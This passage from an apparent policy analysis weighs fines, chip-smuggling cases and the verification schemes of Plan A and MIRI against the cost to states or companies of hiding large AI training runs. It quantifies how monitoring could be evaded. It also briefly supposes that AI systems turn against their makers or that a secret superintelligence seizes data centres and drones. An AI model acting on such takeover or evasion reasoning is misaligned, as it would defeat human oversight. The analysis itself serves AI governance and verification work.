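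The EU's AI Act has much tougher penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

The table compares these fines with the extra cost of hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost is about $140 million for k = 2, $560 million for k = 5 and $1.25 billion for k = 10. A company that had to buy the chips would pay about ten times as much.

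| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of extra cost at k = 2 | At k = 5 | At k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| RAISE Act, repeated violation | $3 million | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| AI Act, turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| AI Act, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 430% | 110% | 48% |
| AI Act, turnover of $200 billion | $6 billion | 4,300% | 1,100% | 480% |

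In California, a company that refused to comply would spend less by breaking the law openly and paying the fine than by doubling its computing bill (k = 2) to avoid the fine. A prosecutor could count several violations, but it would take 140 maximum fines to equal the extra computing cost. The AI Act is the only law under which a large developer would risk more in fines than it would spend on hiding.

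If governments banned large runs but kept fines at these levels, the fines would add little to the deterrent. In the main example, with a $4 billion prize, $1 billion of computing and a 10 percent chance of discovery, the company breaks even at a penalty of 3.6 without any fine. A $600 million fine lowers that only to 3.5, and a $6 billion fine lowers it to 3.

### Chip smugglers in court

Prosecutors have not yet charged anyone with hiding a training run. The closest cases are against people accused of smuggling restricted AI chips to China, most of them sellers and middlemen.

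In October 2026, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small Californian computer company. They accuse him of shipping $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. One order of 27 H100 servers cost about $7.6 million. At that price per server, with eight chips in each, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 H100s, nearly 30 percent of the number needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The alleged shipments began in 2023, about three years before the arrest.

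Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with exporting hundreds of Nvidia chips, including at least 50 H200s, according to *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025). The co-founder of Supermicro was charged in March 2026 with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips and has pleaded not guilty. Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of B300s, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Tom's Hardware).

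Actual punishments can be much lighter than the maximum. Lui could face 20 years in prison, but in June a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Changes in policy also make the threat of prosecution less predictable. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that on the same day in December 2025, the Justice Department announced it had broken up another smuggling network and President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. A company has less reason to fear prosecution for an illegal sale if it expects the government to license such sales later.

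Some buyers have obtained chips less directly. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation, which found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Prosecutions may have helped raise grey-market prices, but they have not stopped the trade.

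### When a government protects the company

A company answers to investors, staff, suppliers and courts, which a state programme can often ignore. Business Standard reported that after Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests, shareholders sued and analysts warned that a lower credit rating could raise its borrowing costs. AI developers that raise billions from outside investors face the same pressure.

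Staff can resign and join a competitor. Suppliers can close a cloud account or withhold support and repairs, as Nvidia says it does for restricted chips that smugglers have sold. Courts can demand documents and question executives under oath.

A government can shield a company from most of this at home, but it has less control over foreign customers and suppliers. Volkswagen's biggest losses came from the United States, which had only a small share of the roughly 11 million affected cars. German prosecutors fined the company 1 billion euros in 2018. At that point it had offered European drivers no compensation, although it later settled with many German owners. The difference suggests that a company which sells abroad has more than its home regulator to fear, though it doesn't prove that Germany protected Volkswagen, because American law gives buyers stronger claims.

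Government protection matters most where inspections would otherwise work well. If the company in the main example faced a 50 percent chance of discovery, its break-even penalty would be 1, so it would have no reason to cheat even if hiding took no extra computing. If a government reduced that chance to 10 percent, the break-even penalty would rise to 3.4. If the government also promised to buy the model for $20 billion, the figure would rise to 17.8, and even a tenfold penalty would no longer deter the company.

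## Expert estimates and scenarios of a state that cheats

People who design international AI agreements usually plan for a great power that signs while secretly preparing to cheat. They have published estimates of how much computing such a state could hide and how much progress it would make. These estimates are the judgements of a small number of people, many of whom want an agreement, and no state has tested them. Hardly any include a break-even penalty. Most are estimates of how many chips would stay hidden, which largely determines whether a given penalty matters.

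### How many chips could stay hidden

The most detailed estimate comes from Plan A, the slowdown by the American and Chinese governments that the AI Futures Project recommended in July 2026. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the governments would find the chips. They would allow sales of new chips only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia, and all the chips would move to licensed sites that the other side could inspect.

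According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (80 percent interval), with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Alexander gives the missing share as 1.5 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that about 99 percent of the computing is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him.

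The interval assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts only a year ahead. A longer head start would presumably let China hide more. The interval covers chips China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American intelligence might suspect the diversion without being able to prove it. The team members had different intuitions about covert programmes while writing, and they say they remain substantially uncertain.

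MIRI's estimate for its own proposed treaty is lower. In its published reply to the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and adds that nobody knows. Some of this compute might come from chips that owners hid before the agreement, or from pooling chips made for other purposes, such as gaming. The two estimates may differ partly because they are for industries of different sizes. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, far more than exist now.

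Chip smuggling is the nearest real-world check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half left no public trace.

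The smuggled chips are a larger share of the world's computing than Plan A allows for. Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei implies that Nvidia will make over 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If world capacity is still growing 2.6-fold a year, the world had at least about 14 million at the end of 2025, and the smuggled chips could have been almost 5 percent of them. The smugglers faced much weaker controls than Plan A would impose, and China had no obligation to help find the chips. But smuggling puts false entries in the sales records that inspectors would later rely on.

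The next table shows how long a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take on each hidden stock, with H100s at 40 percent of peak speed as before. The times apply only if the actor can use all its chips on one run, which becomes less realistic as the stock grows.

| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Source | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | MIRI, low end | 289 days | 1.6 years | 4 years | 8 years |
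| 500,000 | MIRI, high end | 6 days | 12 days | 29 days | 58 days |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI, smuggled chips | 4 days | 9 days | 22 days | 44 days |
| 1.5 million | AI Futures Project, median | 2 days | 4 days | 10 days | 19 days |

With 10,000 chips, a tenfold penalty might prevent the run altogether, because the chips could fail before it finishes. MIRI expects hidden chips to wear out but knows of no good estimate of how fast. One guess in the debate over Plan A is that most fail after about five years of use, in which case an eight-year run would never finish. With 500,000 chips, even a tenfold penalty would delay the state by only about two months.

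The size of the run matters just as much. Five years of fourfold annual growth would raise the compute of a leading model about a thousandfold, to 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of that size would occupy 500,000 chips for 16 years with no penalty, and for 32 years with a twofold penalty. Any measurable penalty would be a serious obstacle to a state trying to match the leaders at that scale, but it would hardly slow a state that only wanted a model as good as today's.

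### A secret programme under Plan A

In one branch of the scenario, China joins the deal but runs a secret programme with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the project's own median estimate. The rest of the world has 200 million, about half of which are used for AI research, so there are roughly 200 H100-equivalents on open research for every hidden one.

The AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden programme would need more than a decade to become decisively dangerous. That surprised some readers, because open developers in the scenario are only about a year from superintelligence when the deal starts. The project explains that computing drives progress and the programme has very little. If only computing mattered, 500,000 chips would need 200 years to do what 100 million chips do in one. The scenario's estimate is much shorter partly because better methods can leak to the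 programme in a way that chips can't. Plan A therefore lets the world's computing grow and tries to hold back research on algorithms.

This reverses the earlier finding that a slowdown makes a penalty easier to absorb. In Plan A, the open world keeps adding chips and the two governments together keep raising the permitted level of AI, so the level the cheater has to reach keeps rising. The argument fails if the hidden programme can discover much better methods on its own. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* asked what would prevent that, and the evidence on past research, discussed below, is not very reassuring.

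The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the programme both stays hidden and progresses fast enough at less than 10 percent and concludes that China would have no reason to try, but neither the estimate nor the conclusion is firmly established.

The 10 percent estimate combines a guess about whether a hidden programme would stay secret with a guess about whether it would move fast enough. At the discovery rate of 0.6 a year assumed earlier, almost no programme would stay hidden for a decade, so speed would hardly matter. At the rate of 0.06 a year suggested by past weapons programmes, 55 percent would stay hidden, and the combined chance would be below 10 percent only if a hidden programme had less than an 18 percent chance of moving fast enough. The project thinks a programme of this size would very likely be discovered, but it is more confident that progress would be slow.

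A state may also accept a 10 percent chance of success if the gain is large enough. Kokotajlo values automating the whole economy at something like $40 trillion a year. A tenth of one year's value is $4 trillion, while 500,000 H100-equivalents at $50,000 each cost $25 billion. If the other 90 percent of cases all ended in discovery, the sanction would have to exceed about $4.4 trillion to deter a risk-neutral state, more than four times the largest sanction in the earlier examples. If the programme instead failed because it was too slow, the state might face no sanction.

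The better argument is that the hidden programme would succeed too late. By then, the rest of the world would have had more than a decade of growth and safety research, so the model might bring little advantage. It is unclear whether China's leaders would see it that way in advance.

A reader of the project's blog objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself for China. On that view, China gains by signing even if its secret programme achieves nothing, and the programme costs little to add. A government might also keep a secret programme mainly in case the agreement failed. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's own analysis gives the agreement a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That is almost five times the highest chance the project gives the secret programme.

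Plan A is meant to limit the value of that insurance. If the deal breaks down, the rival could use remote kill switches to disable chips built since the deal began, or destroy data centres deliberately placed in third countries. Each side would be left with roughly the computing power it had before the deal, and the hidden stock would again be a small part of the total. The cheater's head start would then be what its researchers had learned.

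### MIRI's case that cheating would fail

MIRI wants to halt work towards superintelligence rather than steer it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty, a plan for introducing it in stages and methods for locating existing chips. MIRI divides the problem of cheating into verification and enforcement, and divides verification into monitoring chips and monitoring research.

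MIRI relies on supplier audits, satellite images, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers to catch hidden chips. It is more confident about catching new chips than old ones. Inspectors could install cameras in factories and count components at each stage of production. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. China is building its own supply chain, which MIRI acknowledges is a complication.

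The simplest check on chips at known sites is to switch them off and confirm that they draw no power, but then nobody can use them. Devices that detect what kind of work a chip is doing would allow chips to keep running, though MIRI expects these devices to take years to develop and secure.

The research layer exists because chip controls alone would miss too much AI research. MIRI cites an early study which found that about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations it examined came from work that used less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Chip controls would therefore have prevented only about a third. A secret programme with 10,000 chips could run hundreds of experiments of that size at once, although methods that work on a small scale often need a large test before anyone can rely on them.

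MIRI's proposal would make those large tests harder to hide. Developers would have to report any training above 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of California's threshold, along with its code, and inspectors would check that it used only approved methods. Foreign auditors would also work inside companies that used to do AI research, much as two resident government inspectors work at each American nuclear power station. MIRI admits that it has not yet precisely defined the research it would forbid or settled on a way to verify the ban.

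MIRI thinks the number of people to watch may be small. The leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and MIRI suggests that a few hundred of them matter most. Its gut estimate is that algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present pace without the top 500. If so, the doubling time of nine months cited earlier would become 27 months, and a cheater waiting for better methods to cancel a tenfold penalty would wait seven and a half years instead of two and a half. The plan would be much less effective if AI systems took over the research, which MIRI gives as a reason to act soon. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision.

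The expense of a hidden run plays almost no part in MIRI's argument. MIRI defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching penalties to it, and the penalties it has in mind come from other governments. They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as destroying a country's AI infrastructure. A state unable to prove its innocence would face the same threat, an arrangement that MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint". In terms of the break-even formula, MIRI is relying on a very large S and a high chance that other governments will impose it. States do sometimes bomb secret facilities, as they did in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but programmes can run for years first.

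MIRI also discusses testing some of these guesses. International authorities could run a supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a cheater has, to see how far it gets. MIRI is undecided about the idea because the project might build what the treaty forbids.

### Whether a frightened government would cheat

MIRI's threats depend on leaders believing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Some people argue that such leaders wouldn't want a secret programme at all, because two governments frightened enough to dismantle their own chip industries wouldn't secretly build what they feared. Kokotajlo similarly contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to harm the country that owns them. He thinks that under present conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn against their makers.

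A simple calculation shows how much depends on the leader's beliefs. Let d be the leader's estimate of the chance that a secretly built superintelligence escapes control, A the gain if it doesn't, and X the loss if it does. Leaving aside discovery and expense, building it is worthwhile only if:

(1 − d)A > dX

If d is 50 percent, the leader should refuse whenever disaster would be at least as bad as success would be good, even without a compute penalty. If d is 5 percent, disaster has to be 19 times as bad as success would be good. Two governments could sign the same treaty with very different values of d. China, for instance, might join because it was losing the race and preferred an enforced tie, which Alexander lists among its likely motives.

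The game-theoretic reply is that two governments that are very afraid of AI will agree on a low limit but still be tempted to exceed it. A model slightly above the limit would be only slightly more dangerous than a permitted one, but it could still give its owner an advantage over the other side. The formula therefore applies to that small step instead of to superintelligence as a whole. Those who expect compliance answer that governments sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them.

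A government also has to fear superintelligence more to refrain from cheating than to support a treaty that bans it for both sides. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant considered what would happen if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips and both governments knew it. Each government would have to refrain from building it even though the other could do so unnoticed.

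How much a cheater gains from its rivals' restraint depends on which AI systems and hardware the agreement leaves in place. Under a complete halt, a hidden model only slightly better than the last permitted one would be the best in the world. Under Plan A, it would have to compete with powerful systems available to everyone, but the cheater would also have more hardware to use. One critic worries that a secretly built superintelligence could take control of existing data centres, robots and drones. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, the superintelligence would have to build these first, and other governments would probably notice. The same critic puts the chance of espionage uncovering a secret programme in such a world at over 70 percent.

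A ruler may also have a domestic motive to cheat. Kokotajlo points out that superintelligence would be extremely useful in domestic politics, whereas a nuclear arsenal is of little use there. He offers this as a reason for Americans to want a deal, but it also gives a ruler a reason to want a secret programme even when no foreign rival is close behind. Reassurance about what other countries are doing would not remove that motive.

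Nobody has tested these claims about motive. The Soviet biological weapons programme is discouraging, because Soviet leaders expanded it after signing a ban on weapons that could have infected their own people. But a germ may be easier to contain than a superintelligence, and Soviet leaders may have thought the danger manageable. The politicians' answers to hypothetical questions, described earlier, suggest that leaders take more risks when they feel they are losing. That would support the case for fear only if leaders saw AI itself, rather than their rival, as the main threat.

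### Evidence without a response

Several critics accept that Plan A would reveal a violation but doubt that anyone would act on it. Their doubt is Iklé's 1961 objection applied to data centres. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best published blueprint but says its weakest link is people's conduct rather than the technology. The same critic argues in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* that the people in charge can explain away evidence, and finds an example in one of the plan's appendices.

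The hidden-chip estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent covers what China could take before the evidence became unambiguous. If American leaders wanted to save the deal, they could keep asking for better proof, and the amount China could safely take would rise. In that case, a rule agreed beforehand about how much evidence is enough would help more than a larger compute penalty.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario says that Plan A has no such procedures for making decisions and is therefore only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's chip use, but says far less about how they would decide what to do next. Friedman objects more broadly that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it stipulates the political change the policy requires. He notes that individual members of the team give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. The summary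 of Kokotajlo's interview gives 5 to 20 percent.

MIRI's threats have the opposite problem. They would deter almost any government that believed them, but a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres is hard to believe. MIRI replies that leaders who understood the danger from AI would regard such an attack as self-defence. Its estimates of states' motive to cheat and of their willingness to enforce the rules therefore both depend on how seriously leaders take that danger. If leaders were less afraid than MIRI expects, more of them would cheat and fewer would be willing to punish cheating.

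### Inspection and secrets

A government might also refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as the risk of leaks. One proposed check has a verifier's own computer repeat a sample of the work done in a data centre. That computer could leak the data it processes, including customers' conversations and the developer's methods. Engineers think they could limit any leak to about a kilobit per second. At that rate, stealing a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a ten-kilobyte description of a valuable training method would take 80 seconds.

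Cryptography may eventually offer a way round this by proving that a chip did permitted work without revealing the work. In one set of small experiments, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. If the verifier asked for a proof of only one calculation in a billion, the proofs would use 0.1 percent of a data centre's capacity. Experts warn, however, that the overhead could be far greater for longer texts.

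Plan A mostly avoids the problem by having developers publish how they train their models and keep only their dealings with customers private. Inspectors would then have less to steal, but a secret programme could use the same publications. MIRI would instead restrict dangerous research, which denies a cheater that help but requires foreign auditors inside the companies. Some readers of the AI Futures Project's blog object to the monitoring itself, and one finds the idea of two governments watching all computing in real time at least as frightening as superintelligence.

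In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification will be and still finds workable approaches for some international agreements. Like MIRI, Harack regards political barriers as part of the problem, and expects near-term research and changes in state policy to reduce the costs of inspection and the security concerns. The report does not settle how large a penalty would deter anyone, since a state may cheat on an agreement even if others can verify it.

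Harack is least hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. Such devices have little to do with training, but a state that had secretly trained a forbidden model might find it much easier to hide the model's use in its armed forces.
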